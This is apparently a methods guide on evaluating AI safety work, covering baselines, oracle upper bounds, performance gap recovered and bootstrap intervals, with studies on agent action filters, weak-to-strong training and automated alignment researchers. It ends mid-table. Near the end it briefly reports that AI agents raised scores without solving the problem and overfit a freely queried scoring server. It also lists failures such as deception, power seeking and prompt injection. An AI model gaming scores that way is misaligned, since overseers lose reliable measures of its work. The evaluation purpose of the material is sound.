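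When an agent's job is to improve something, the simple alternative can be the same agent with fewer powers. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents the best published models from 20 scientific benchmarks and twelve hours to improve them. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the scores by an average of 10.4% relative to the published models. The study tests capability, but its design would work equally well for an agent that improves safety filters.

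Zhong and colleagues checked whether the agent had merely adjusted settings, such as the learning rate, that an automatic search could also have adjusted. On six benchmarks, they ran the same agent with the same time and hardware but allowed it only to run standard searches over the existing settings. It could not change the model's structure or training objective.

| Benchmark | Had the original researchers tuned the model? | Gain by the full agent (mean of four runs) | Gain from tuning only |
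|---|---|---|---|
| ATAT (astronomical events) | Yes | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| DART-Eval (DNA activity) | No | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| TIDMAD (dark-matter signals) | No | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| CheMixHub (chemical mixtures) | Yes | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | Yes | 45.9% | 4.3% |
| PFDelta (power grids) | Yes | 47.9% | 4.6% |

Tuning can't account for the three largest gains. On Mars-Bench, for example, the full agent replaced the image-recognition model with a stronger one. On ATAT, one of the four full runs made the model 0.3% worse, so Zhong and colleagues overstate that result when they write that tuning stayed well below the full agent on every benchmark.

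Tuning recovered nearly half of the gain on DART-Eval and TIDMAD, the only two of the six whose original researchers had left the settings untuned. Two cases don't establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with part of the agent's gain coming from an untuned starting model. Across all 20 benchmarks, ten starting models had already had some tuning. An even tougher alternative would also try a fixed list of standard changes, such as swapping in a larger pretrained model, because most of the agents' improvements came from routine engineering of this kind.

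### Rules written by the benchmark's author

A rule-based system can also be the method under test. If the same person writes the rules, the test cases and the correct answers, the score may mostly reflect how well the rules match their author's own cases.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a file or sending data to a website, and decides whether to allow it, warn about it, block it or refer it for review. The system relies mainly on 170 written rules. Yang tested it on an internal set of 300 cases used in writing the rules, and on a later set of 630. For comparison, Yang wrote a list of 50 patterns for well-known dangerous commands and gave DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, a short prompt asking it to judge each action.

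The paper doesn't list the score for giving the same verdict every time, but it follows from the number of cases with each label.

| System | 300 internal cases | 630 later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant verdict | 44.3% (always allow) | 54.6% (always block) |
| List of 50 patterns | 49.3% | 37.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with a short prompt | 82.3% | 85.1% |
| AgentTrust, rules only | 95.0% | 95.4% |

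The pattern list is a weak alternative, scoring only five points above a constant verdict on the first set and well below one on the second. But AgentTrust is itself largely a longer list of patterns, so this result doesn't show that pattern lists can't work. An early version of AgentTrust with 22 rules scored 44.3% on the 300 cases, and the next version, with 68 rules, scored 94.0%. A list of about 50 patterns might have done far better if Yang had developed it against those cases in the same way.

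Yang's test of NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for controlling chatbots, has a similar problem. With DeepSeek-V3 as its underlying model, the toolkit wrongly objected to 96.2% of the safe actions in the internal set. When Yang prompted the same model directly, it objected to only 7.5% of them, so the prompt or the way NeMo Guardrails used the model's answer must account for most of the difference. Yang says that the toolkit's result isn't due to poor tuning, but somebody who knew the toolkit well might have got a much better score from it.

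The short prompt is the most informative alternative, and it beats AgentTrust on one important measure. On the 630 later cases, it let through 1.7% of the actions that should have been blocked, compared with 6.4% for AgentTrust. Yang claims that AgentTrust is ahead on every measure there, but the paper's own figures contradict this. AgentTrust does raise fewer false alarms, and it takes about two milliseconds per action, while the language model takes more than a second.

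Yang discusses the danger of judging one's own work and took several precautions. One was to put four rules that recognise made-up website names from the test cases, such as evil.com, in a separate file that the normal system never loads. The internal score would be 97.0% with these rules, but Yang's headline figure is the 95.0% scored without them. This is good practice, and the two-point difference lets readers see how much those rules raise the score.

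Yang also wrote the 630 later cases, after freezing a version of the rules, and chose kinds of software that the first set didn't cover. But when a case exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the case in the test, so the result is not a test on unseen cases, as Yang acknowledges. The paper gives two accuracies for this set, 96.7% in the abstract and 95.4% in the comparison with other systems, and only the second is comparable with the alternatives in the table. A cleaner procedure would be to report the score before any repairs and then write new cases to test the repaired rules.

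The labels are harder to fix. Yang assigned them alone for the internal set, using a written procedure based on whether an action is reversible, how far its effects reach and whether it involves passwords or keys. The procedure makes the labels more consistent, but rules written by the same person may have the same blind spots as the procedure. Yang published all the cases and labels and invited others to dispute them. A stronger check would be to have a second person label a sample before publication, without seeing the rules or their results.

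### Testing brittle rules on shifted data

A keyword rule is brittle, meaning that a small change in wording can defeat it. This is a reason to test the rule on changed wording rather than leave it out, because the comparison shows how much robustness the more expensive method adds. If the invented team's rule fell from 68% to 55% on reworded answers while the new detector fell from 78% to 75%, the detector's lead would double from 10 to 20 points.

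AgentTrust has a component that rewrites disguised commands, such as a delete command hidden inside a variable, into their plain form before the rules are applied. Switching it off made no difference on the internal cases, which alone would have made the component look useless, but few of those cases contain disguised commands. On the 630 later cases, about 95 of which contain disguised commands, switching it off raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.4% to 15.7%.

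Simple methods can also be more robust than complex ones. In the DeepMind study, the linear probe kept almost all of its accuracy on new jailbreaks, while the probes the team had expected to be more robust lost some of theirs.

The evaluator should decide on the changes before seeing any results and apply the same ones to every system. Rewording answers only to avoid the phrases on the keyword list would be unfair, because that change is designed to make only the rule fail. A better set of changes would also include some that might cause the detector to make mistakes, such as making answers unusually short or using answers from a different chatbot.

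## Choosing an oracle upper bound

An oracle upper bound helps explain a disappointing score by showing how a similar system does when given the missing information. The invented team's new detector scores 78% and the detector trained on true labels scores 82%, so better labels would probably add only about four points. The remaining 18 points to 100% would have to come from something else, such as a better detector design, more training data or corrections to the answer key. If the detector trained on true labels had scored 95%, the same 78% would mean that the method loses a lot by learning from the old detector's labels.

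The right upper bound depends on what the reader wants to know.

| Question | Upper bound to measure |
|---|---|
| How much do poor training labels cost? | The same model trained on true labels |
| How much does a judge lose by not seeing the source? | The same judge with the source text |
| How close is an unlearned model to one that never saw the data? | A model retrained without the data |
| How much could choosing between systems add? | The best system for each case, picked in hindsight |
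| Can anyone do the task, and will the grader accept it? | A scripted reference solution |
| How clear are the correct answers? | Agreement between human labellers |
| How much of the scale is left? | The perfect-score ceiling |

### The same model trained on true labels

The evaluator builds this upper bound by keeping the method's model, training examples and tuning procedure, and retraining with true labels in place of the imperfect ones. The score shows roughly what better labels could add if nothing else changed, but not what a larger model or a different training procedure could achieve.

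Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used this kind of reference to study reward models, which score a chatbot's answers so that developers can train it towards higher-scoring ones. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. Each case is a pair of answers, one labelled as preferred, and accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. They followed the weak-to-strong design of Burns and colleagues, with a small teacher model, a student several times larger, and the larger model trained directly on true labels as the reference.

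### How a method can beat its upper bound

Le and colleagues' own method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty that keeps the student's activations close to those of the original model. On new pairs from the training dataset, students trained with ANCHOR scored an average of 0.11 points higher than the reference over 12 combinations of dataset and model family. This difference is small compared with the variation between training runs, so it isn't evidence that a weak teacher's labels are better than true ones. Some combinations showed much larger differences, in both directions. With Qwen models, the student scored 2.49 points above the reference on one helpfulness dataset and 3.16 points below it on another.

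The reference is one trained model, not a mathematical limit. It had better labels than the student but, as Le and colleagues describe it, no anchoring penalty. The penalty can't fully explain why students beat the reference, because students trained on the teacher's labels without the penalty also beat it in five of the 12 combinations. The form of the teacher's labels may have helped, since they gave a probability for each pair, while a true label gives only the winner. Human preferences also contain mistakes that a model can learn.

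In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) used Mistral-7B as the weak teacher and Llama3-8B as the strong student. On two tests, the teacher scored higher than the "strong ceiling", which is the student's score with true labels. The teacher scored 89.4% on Hellaswag, a test of common sense, and the ceiling was 89.1%. On a dataset of ethical judgements, the ceiling was 2.9 points below the teacher. Mistral-7B was probably the better model for these tasks, since it also scored higher than Llama3-8B on both when the study used it as the strong model with true labels. Guo and Yang gave no PGR for these two comparisons because there was no gap to recover.

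In *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning*, Yang, Ma and Liu (2024) reported that a student with a weak teacher exceeded its ceiling on the harder problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark. The ceiling came from ordinary training on correct solutions, while their method had a second training stage in which the student learned from contrasts between good and bad solutions.

If a method beats its reference, the evaluator should give the reference the method's other improvements. For Le and colleagues, that would mean training a model with ANCHOR on true labels. If the new model scores higher, it is the better upper bound.

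### Splitting the gap on unfamiliar data

Le and colleagues also tested each student on the other datasets in its category, comparing it with a model trained on true labels from the dataset used for testing. ANCHOR's mean gap rose to 5.45 points, but that gap reflects both the student's weak teacher and its training on a different dataset.

To separate the effects of transfer and weak supervision, Le and colleagues used a third model, trained on true labels from the student's own dataset. The gap between this model and the other model trained on true labels measures the difficulty of transfer, and the gap between it and the student measures the performance lost to weak supervision.

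For example, one student trained on HelpSteer3 with weak supervision scored 71.82% on UltraFeedback. A model trained on true labels from HelpSteer3 scored 73.50%, and one trained on true labels from UltraFeedback scored 77.31%. Of the total gap of 5.49 points, 3.81 therefore come from transfer difficulty and 1.68 from weak supervision.

| Training method | Mean gap on the same dataset | Mean gap on other datasets | Transfer difficulty | Weak supervision |
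|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training on the teacher's labels | 1.01 | 6.37 | 5.22 | 1.15 |
| Added reward for confident predictions | 1.56 | 6.27 | 5.22 | 1.05 |
| SEAM (the strong model helps with labelling) | 8.73 | 8.05 | 5.22 | 2.83 |
| ANCHOR | -0.11 | 5.45 | 5.22 | 0.23 |

Transfer difficulty is the same in every row because it doesn't involve the student. For ANCHOR it makes up nearly all of the gap, so better labels for the original dataset would hardly help on average, but labels from the new dataset might help a lot. A reader who saw only the 5.45 would probably blame the weak teacher.

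The 0.23 is an average of positive and negative values. When the student trained on HelpSteer3 was tested on Anthropic Helpful, it scored 0.17 points above the model trained on HelpSteer3's true labels, but both were more than 11 points below the model trained on Anthropic Helpful. The 5.22 isn't fixed, because another training method might transfer better. The datasets differ in their prompts, answer styles and labelling criteria, and Le and colleagues could not separate the effects of these differences. If two groups of labellers want different things, a model that learns from one group can't fully satisfy the other.

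### A judge with the source text

In research on AI debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a version in which the debaters can read a passage but the judge sees only their arguments. The natural upper bound is the same judge's score when given the passage. The gap between this score and the judge's score without the passage shows how much the judge could gain from information that the debate failed to pass on.

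Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much a source text helps in a different kind of oversight, where a language model judge checks another model's writing for errors. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an assistant answered that the passages it had retrieved didn't allow an estimate. The judge found nothing wrong in three attempts when it saw only this answer. Given the passages as well, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

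Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho ran three judges on the benchmark LLM-AggreFact with and without the source. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items that a judge flags and the share of sound items that it doesn't flag. Guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but even the best score without the source was far below the worst score with it, so the low scores were mainly due to the missing source.

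An informed judge can still make mistakes, and its score depends on how the evaluator presents the information. Placing the source among ten irrelevant documents lowered the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. On news summaries, adding a correct reference summary beside the article erased 82% of the precision gained from the article. Extra information can therefore lower an upper bound, so the evaluator should try several presentations on separate validation cases and use the best.

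If the oracle information contains the answer, the score may show almost nothing about the judge. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges had to notice when a document was out of date. When given a correct record of the documents, they did about as well as a program that looked up the answer.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, argue that hiding a passage from a judge is a poor substitute for a difference in ability. Reading the passage can help a judge that lacks it, but a judge that can't follow an expert's argument may still be confused even with every document available. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) doesn't use hidden passages, and its judge always sees the problem and the proposed answer. That kind of test has no source text to add, so a more expert judge would make a better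 upper bound.

### A model retrained without the data

Unlearning methods try to remove information, such as private data or dangerous knowledge, from a trained model. The usual reference is a model retrained from scratch without that data. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) calls this retraining "exact unlearning" but notes that it often costs too much to repeat for every removal request.

The goal is to match this reference, and a method can overshoot it. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026), a paper on recognising how engaged people are rather than on safety, explains that poor performance on the forgotten data is a bad measure of success, because a method can easily ruin a model's predictions about the people it should forget without bringing the model any closer to one that never saw them.

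In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small language models two sets of invented facts and then tried to remove one set. Their reference was a model given the same training without that set. Some methods that directly suppress the unwanted facts made them much less likely than they were in the reference model, which had never learned them.

Other methods only appeared to match it. The usual comparison tests the facts in the same wording used in training. Yang and Yeung tested paraphrases on models that had passed this comparison, and the models still assigned higher probability to the removed facts than to facts they had never learned. The average difference was 2.82 nats of log-probability, or a factor of about 17 in probability.

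When Yang and Yeung retrained the reference independently, its results on individual facts also shifted, by up to 0.93 nats at the 90th percentile. They treat smaller differences as indistinguishable from retraining noise.

They also tested the reference against their own pass marks for forgetting, damage to the facts the model should keep, and recovery after relearning. It passed all three in only 1 of 45 combinations of model and random seed, so the pass marks were wrong. The low pass rate among the unlearned models, 3 of 820, was therefore not good evidence that the methods had failed. The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters, so the same distances may not apply to frontier models, but checking that the reference can pass the test is worthwhile at any size.

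### The best of several systems in hindsight

One way to set an oracle upper bound is to run several systems on the same cases and count a case as correct if any of them got it right. The result is the highest score a program could get on those cases by choosing one system's answer each time. A new system could score higher by giving correct answers that none of the others gave.

Choosing the better of two detectors for each answer in hindsight can produce a high score through luck. The invented team's new detector gets 44 of the 200 answers wrong. If the keyword rule is right on 24 of those, the hindsight score for the pair is 90%. This is weak evidence for combining them, because a coin flip would be right on about 22 of the 44, which would give the detector and the coin a hindsight score of about 89%. Pairing a program that always says "honest" with one that always says "deceptive" would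 give 100%.

The evaluator should therefore report the hindsight score of the same pool with a coin flip in place of the added system. Case selection can also fix the hindsight score in advance. Jiang and colleagues define their task using questions on which two expert models disagree and one is right, so a hindsight pick would score 100%. If their experiments follow that definition, tossing a coin between the two answers would score 50%. Their judges scored 49.2% after a standard debate and 62.1% with the paper's proposed collaborative procedure.

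### A scripted reference solution

For an agent benchmark, the evaluator can write a sequence of actions that solves each task, run it and check that the grader passes it. A pass proves that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts at least one solution. It doesn't prove that an agent could find the solution from the information it has, or that the grader accepts other valid solutions.

If the reference solution fails on 5 tasks out of 100, the evaluator should repair or remove those tasks before treating 100% as reachable. Chen paired this check with a run that does nothing, which must fail, because a grader that passes everything would also pass the reference solution. Chen also tested the grader with an accepted alternative spelling of a required answer.

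Scoring the answer key itself is a weaker check. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026), a study of judges that look at images, included an oracle with the true answers, which scored 1.0 throughout. The paper notes that this only confirms the scoring code works, since the oracle's answers are correct by definition. To validate the test cases, people checked 50 from each of two datasets.

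### Agreement between human labellers

Disagreement among human reviewers limits how closely any system can agree with all of them. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) had two groups of people independently review 104 attempts that benchmarks had marked as failures. The groups gave the same verdict on 85.6% of them. Where they differed, a system could match at most one group, so its average agreement with the two could not exceed 92.8%.

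The 85.6% is not itself a limit. A system scored against the majority vote of several labellers could do better than any one of them. The rate also depends on the cases, and Dong and colleagues deliberately included all 74 on which two language models had disagreed, so people would probably agree more often on a typical sample. Raw agreement can also look high because most cases have the same verdict. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59. (A human baseline is different, because it scores people against an answer key.)

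### Why 100% may be out of reach

A perfect score can serve as the upper bound without any measurement, but a faulty benchmark can make it unattainable. In their July 2026 audit, Dong and colleagues examined 150 failures from five benchmarks for agents that operate computers, and concluded that 23 (15.3%) were not the agent's fault. In 16 of these, the grader had rejected valid work, and in the other seven, the task was broken. One OSWorld task asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. In AssistantBench, which uses the live web, agents encountered search engines that no longer worked and tests meant to block bots.

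No agent can pass a broken task, but a grader that rejects valid work only penalises agents that solve the task in an unexpected way. In WebArena, for example, answer matching rejected acceptable answers in five of 23 audited failures. An agent that happened to phrase its answers in the form the grader accepted would have passed those tasks without being more capable.

Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks. At the audit's average rates, about four of its 40 failures would be valid work marked as failing and about two would come from broken tasks, so roughly six points of the apparent room for improvement wouldn't be real. The problem grows as agents improve, because the same two broken tasks would account for a third of the failures of an agent that passed 94.

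The 15.3% is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. The rate also varied by benchmark, and the audit found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures from WorkArena, a benchmark of office software tasks. On the 104 attempts that two language models and both human groups judged, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on the reviewer. Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so their figures don't measure how many passes were undeserved.

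A perfect score can also be unreachable when the target behaviour is mostly absent. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tests models that answer questions about another model's activations, partly to uncover hidden behaviour. Most of the models in one set did not show emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour that appears after narrow training). The paper says it is unclear whether any score above 2/5 is attainable for them.

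### Labelling the oracle

A reader who skims a headline scorecard may take the highest row for the best product. The evaluator can prevent this with a few rules:

- Name the row after the information it uses, such as "same detector, trained on true labels". "Oracle" or "ceiling" alone is too vague.
- Put the row apart from the systems that people can use, and leave it out of rankings and claims about the best result.
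- State why nobody can deploy it. The information may not exist in real use, or the system may cost too much. If cost is the only obstacle, as with retraining, give the cost, because some readers may be able to pay it.
- List what the oracle shares with the tested method and what differs, including the model, the amount of training data and the tuning.
- Report the variation between training runs, as for any other trained system.
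- If the method beats the oracle, print both scores unchanged and call the oracle a reference, since it has turned out not to be an upper bound.

For the invented team, the row could read "Same detector trained on true labels (for reference only, since these labels are unavailable in real use): 82%".

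## Reporting a gain as a share of the gap

The hypothetical team could correctly report its eight-point gain as either "67% of the gap closed" or "27% of the gap closed", because each percentage divides the gain by a different gap.

### The two formulas

Burns and colleagues defined performance gap recovered in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*:

PGR = (method − weak teacher) / (oracle − weak teacher)

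Headroom closed has the same form:

Headroom closed = (method − start) / (perfect score − start)

The detectors scored 70% (old), 78% (new) and 82% (oracle), so PGR is 8/12, or 67%. With a perfect score of 100%, headroom closed is 8/30, or 27%. In both formulas, 0 means no improvement, 1 means the method reached the limit, and a negative value means it did worse than the teacher or the starting score. Both formulas also work where lower scores are safer. If a defence cuts successful attacks from 40% to 10%, and a perfect score is 0%, headroom closed is (10 − 40)/(0 − 40), or 75%.

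For accuracy, headroom closed is the share of errors that the method removed. The old detector got 60 of the 200 answers wrong and the new one got 44 wrong, so it removed 16 of the 60 errors. PGR is narrower and measures how much of the benefit of true labels the team got without having them.

A poor oracle inflates PGR. If the team had trained its oracle carelessly and it had scored 79%, the same new detector would have a PGR of 8/9, or 89%. A poor oracle can't inflate headroom closed, which is measured against a fixed perfect score, but the headroom may include points that no system can reach.

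The teacher affects PGR just as much. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trained the same student, Qwen-14B, on science questions labelled by two different teachers, GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B. GPT-2 scored 64.7%, and the student scored 77.9% after plain training on its labels. Qwen-1.8B scored 83.8%, and the student trained the same way on its labels scored 88.1%. The ceiling was 93.4% in both cases. The second student was ten points better, yet its PGR was slightly lower (45% against 46%) because its teacher was much closer to the ceiling. PGR can therefore rank methods that share a teacher, a student and a dataset, but it is a poor way to compare results across studies. Printing the teacher, student and ceiling accuracies next to the PGR lets readers see the size of the gain and the gap.

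### How uncertain the share is

All three detector scores come from 200 answers, so they are uncertain. Suppose first that the team had tested each detector on a separate set of 200. The 12-point gap between the old detector and the oracle would then have a 95% interval of about 4 to 20 points, and the 8-point gain would have one of about −1 to 17. The PGR, which is the gain divided by the gap, could be anywhere from slightly below zero to over 150%.

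In fact the team tested all three on the same answers, which helps a great deal. Some answers are hard for every detector and others are easy for every detector, and neither kind affects the difference between two scores. Only the answers on which the detectors disagree do. A paired bootstrap makes use of this:

1. Put the 200 answers in a table, with one row per answer and one column per detector, showing whether each detector was right.
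2. Draw 200 rows at random, putting each row back after drawing it, so that some rows appear several times and others not at all.
3. Calculate the three accuracies and the PGR from the drawn rows.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the PGRs.

It is "paired" because each draw takes a whole row, which keeps the detectors' results on one answer together. If the test set had several answers to each question, the team would draw whole questions instead, because answers to the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

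The result depends on how much the detectors overlap. Suppose the new detector corrects 24 of the old one's mistakes and makes 8 new ones, the oracle corrects 32 and makes 8 new ones, and the two share 20 corrections and 4 new mistakes.

| Quantity | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval, separate test sets | Approximate 95% interval, same answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from old detector to oracle | 12 points | 4 to 20 | 6 to 18 |
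| Gain of the new detector | 8 points | −1 to 17 | 3 to 13 |
| PGR | 67% | −8% to 156% | 29% to 109% |
| Headroom closed | 27% | −2% to 49% | 10% to 42% |

With pairing, the team can be fairly confident that the new detector is better than the old one. But the interval for PGR still runs from 29% to 109%, which is too wide to settle whether to pay for better labels. With 800 answers in the same proportions, it would shrink to about 50% to 85%.

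The bootstrap measures only the variation from which answers ended up in the test set. Training the same detector with a different random seed would also change its score, and the team would have to train each detector several times to measure by how much.

### When the gap is close to zero or negative

When the gap is small, small differences in accuracy become large differences in PGR. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 70B to solve school mathematics problems using answers from the smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct. Training on all the answers gave an accuracy of 75.20% and a PGR of 7.19%. Their method first trains the larger model only on questions that the smaller model answers consistently, then has the larger model answer the discarded questions. It reached an accuracy of 81.50% and a PGR of 120.50%.

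A gain of 6.3 points in accuracy thus became one of 113 points in PGR. The published figures imply that the teacher and the ceiling were only about 5.6 points apart in accuracy, so solving one more of the 1,319 problems added about 1.4 points to PGR.

On a harder test of 500 problems, the same method with DeepSeek models had a PGR of 126.83%. That is a lead of 11 problems over the ceiling, which is well within chance, so it doesn't show that weak labels beat true ones. Shi and colleagues also tried several cutoffs for how consistent the teacher had to be and describe these PGRs as peaks, so the PGRs probably include some luck.

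When the teacher outscores the oracle, the gap is negative and worse methods get a higher PGR, so Guo and Yang rightly left PGR out in those cases. Suppose a teacher scores 82% and the oracle 80%. A method that scores 78%, worse than both, would have a PGR of (78 − 82)/(80 − 82), or 200%. A method that scores 84%, better than both, would have a PGR of −100%.

A bootstrap can reveal this problem. When the measured gap is only slightly above zero, some resamples will have a gap near zero and others a negative one, so the PGRs swing between very large positive and negative values. The middle 95% of those values is not a meaningful interval. A reasonable rule, set before anyone sees the results, is to calculate PGR only if the 95% interval for the gap lies entirely above zero, and otherwise to report only the three scores.

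A negative PGR should stay in the table when the gap is large. With GPT-2 as the teacher on BoolQ, adding a reward for confident predictions gave Qwen-14B a PGR of −10.8%. The gap was 25 points, and Qwen-14B scored 2.7 points below its teacher.

Small gaps also distort averages. If a method gains 10 points on a dataset with a 20-point gap and 2 points on a dataset with a 1-point gap, its PGRs are 50% and 200%, with a mean of 125%. Dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 12/21, or 57%, which describes the overall result much better.

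Headroom closed has the same weakness when the starting score is almost perfect. A detector that starts at 98% accuracy on 200 answers makes four errors, so correcting one of them closes 25% of the headroom.

### An automated search with a PGR of 0.97

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, tried to raise PGR without human help. Each agent could propose a training method, run it, submit predictions to a scoring server and read what the others had found. The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction.

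The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which is about eight times larger. Their task was to judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The researchers split the training data between the teacher and the student. They held out two test sets, one from the same sources as the training data (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3) and one from different sources (RM-Bench and RewardBench 2). The floor of the scale was the teacher's score, and the ceiling was the student's score when trained on true labels.

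Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of at most 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, with 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's shorter account of the study, reports that a second team of agents without assigned directions still reached almost three times the human figure. The agents' lead therefore doesn't depend on one lucky run.

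The 0.97 is hard to interpret because the write-up's text gives PGRs but not the accuracies of the teacher and the ceiling. A reader can't tell whether the agents gained three percentage points or thirty, or how wide an interval to put around the ratio. The 0.97 is also probably too high, because the agents could submit as often as they liked and got a score back each time. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set.

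The ceiling may also have been too low for some of the methods. One method with a PGR of 0.93 combines the predictions of 16 trained copies of the student, which usually raises accuracy whatever labels the copies learned from. If the ceiling was a single model, as in the original design, part of the recovered gap came from combining copies and not from making better use of a weak teacher. Sixteen copies trained on true labels would be a fairer ceiling for that method.

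### Transfer to other tasks and to a production model

The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on checking answers to mathematics problems and checking computer code, tasks that were not part of the search. They allowed changes to the settings but not to the methods.

| Task | Best method, PGR | Second method, PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences (used in the search) | 0.97 | not given |
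| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Code | 0.47 | below 0 |

On code, 0.47 was still about double the human-tuned baseline. The second method did worse there than the weak teacher it was supposed to improve on. Wen and colleagues say this is because the method relies on the student's judgements before training, which are much poorer for code than for mathematics. This is plausible, and it suggests an easy check of those judgements before using the method elsewhere.

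The last test used Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, with Anthropic's own training systems and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge. The method requires the untrained model to show a clear preference between two answers, and the preferences they extracted were too weak to correct the labels. They had asked only for a one-token choice between A and B and had not tried letting the model reason first.

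The result can't be compared directly with 0.97 because it is in points, not PGR. If true labels would have added 2 points in that setting, 0.5 would be a quarter of the gap, and if they would have added 10, it would be a twentieth. A ceiling measured on the production model would have shown what the share was.

Sources disagree about which method the researchers tried in production. Anthropic calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reports that the winning method failed there. But according to the full write-up, it was a method that estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be right, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the original task. So the test is evidence that one good method did not carry over to production, at least in a first attempt, but not evidence about the method that scored 0.97.

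### Headroom closed on ten alignment failures

In a follow-up study in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner measured headroom closed instead. They asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to train unwanted behaviour out of small open models (roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters). Each of the ten behaviours had its own search, in which five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed method got about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

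| Failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape the text | 60% |
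| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information wrongly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The searches used five different target models between them, and each had its own benchmarks and starting scores, so this shouldn't be read as a ranking of how easy the failures are to fix. For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked the model with the most room to improve and required a starting score below 0.9 on every benchmark, which keeps the denominator from getting too small.

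Every search used three to five benchmarks, and the percentages are geometric means of the headroom closed on each. The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, which drops sharply when any one number is small. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 1% has an ordinary mean of about 60% but a geometric mean of 20%, and a method that leaves any benchmark at or below its starting score gets zero overall. The researchers wanted this because it stops an agent from scoring well by improving on one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

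It also means that the 26% for sycophancy doesn't match the result on any single benchmark. The winning method closed about 68% of the headroom on one and 33% on another, which implies less than 10% on the third. The ordinary mean of the three would be about 36%. Readers need the separate scores because a company that cares most about the third kind of sycophancy would gain very little from this method.

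A share of the gap also doesn't show whether a method made the model worse at other tasks. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly lowered scores on general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. The winning methods all passed, but the instruction-following score fell in all ten searches, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check used only 200 instruction-following prompts, so it could detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. The researchers acknowledge that passing it rules out a collapse but doesn't show that nothing changed. Because the score fell in every search, the results suggest that most of the loss was real.

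### Picking the best of 150 scores

The agents tried about 150 or more methods for most failures, and the headline percentage is the highest score among the methods that passed the capability check. Chen and colleagues warn that choosing the highest score biases the percentage upwards, just as picking the best of twelve keyword lists by test score would have done.

The bias can be large. Suppose the invented team trained 150 versions of its detector, each truly 78% accurate, and their mistakes were unrelated. The best would score between 85% and 86% on the 200 test answers, above the oracle's 82%. That would give a PGR of about 130%, although no version was any better than the others. Real versions tend to make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect, and the August scores combine several benchmarks, which reduces it further. But the bias doesn't disappear, and an ordinary bootstrap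 on the winner's answers won't reveal it, because it doesn't account for the other versions tried.

To keep this luck out of their final test, Chen and colleagues first used another benchmark for each failure, which the agents never saw. The top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on all ten. The researchers then used these benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, so the benchmarks became validation data too. For the final test they used Petri, a tool in which one model holds a conversation designed to provoke bad behaviour and a judge rates the worst moment from 1 to 10, with lower being safer. They did not use the Petri scores to select anything, and the chosen methods beat the untrained models in almost every comparison.

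The agents in both studies sometimes raised their scores without solving the problem, which is another reason to keep a test set that no agent can query or train towards.

For two of the failures, the researchers also ran Petri on methods from lower down the leaderboard.

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception, Petri score | Prompt injection, Petri score |
|---|---|---|
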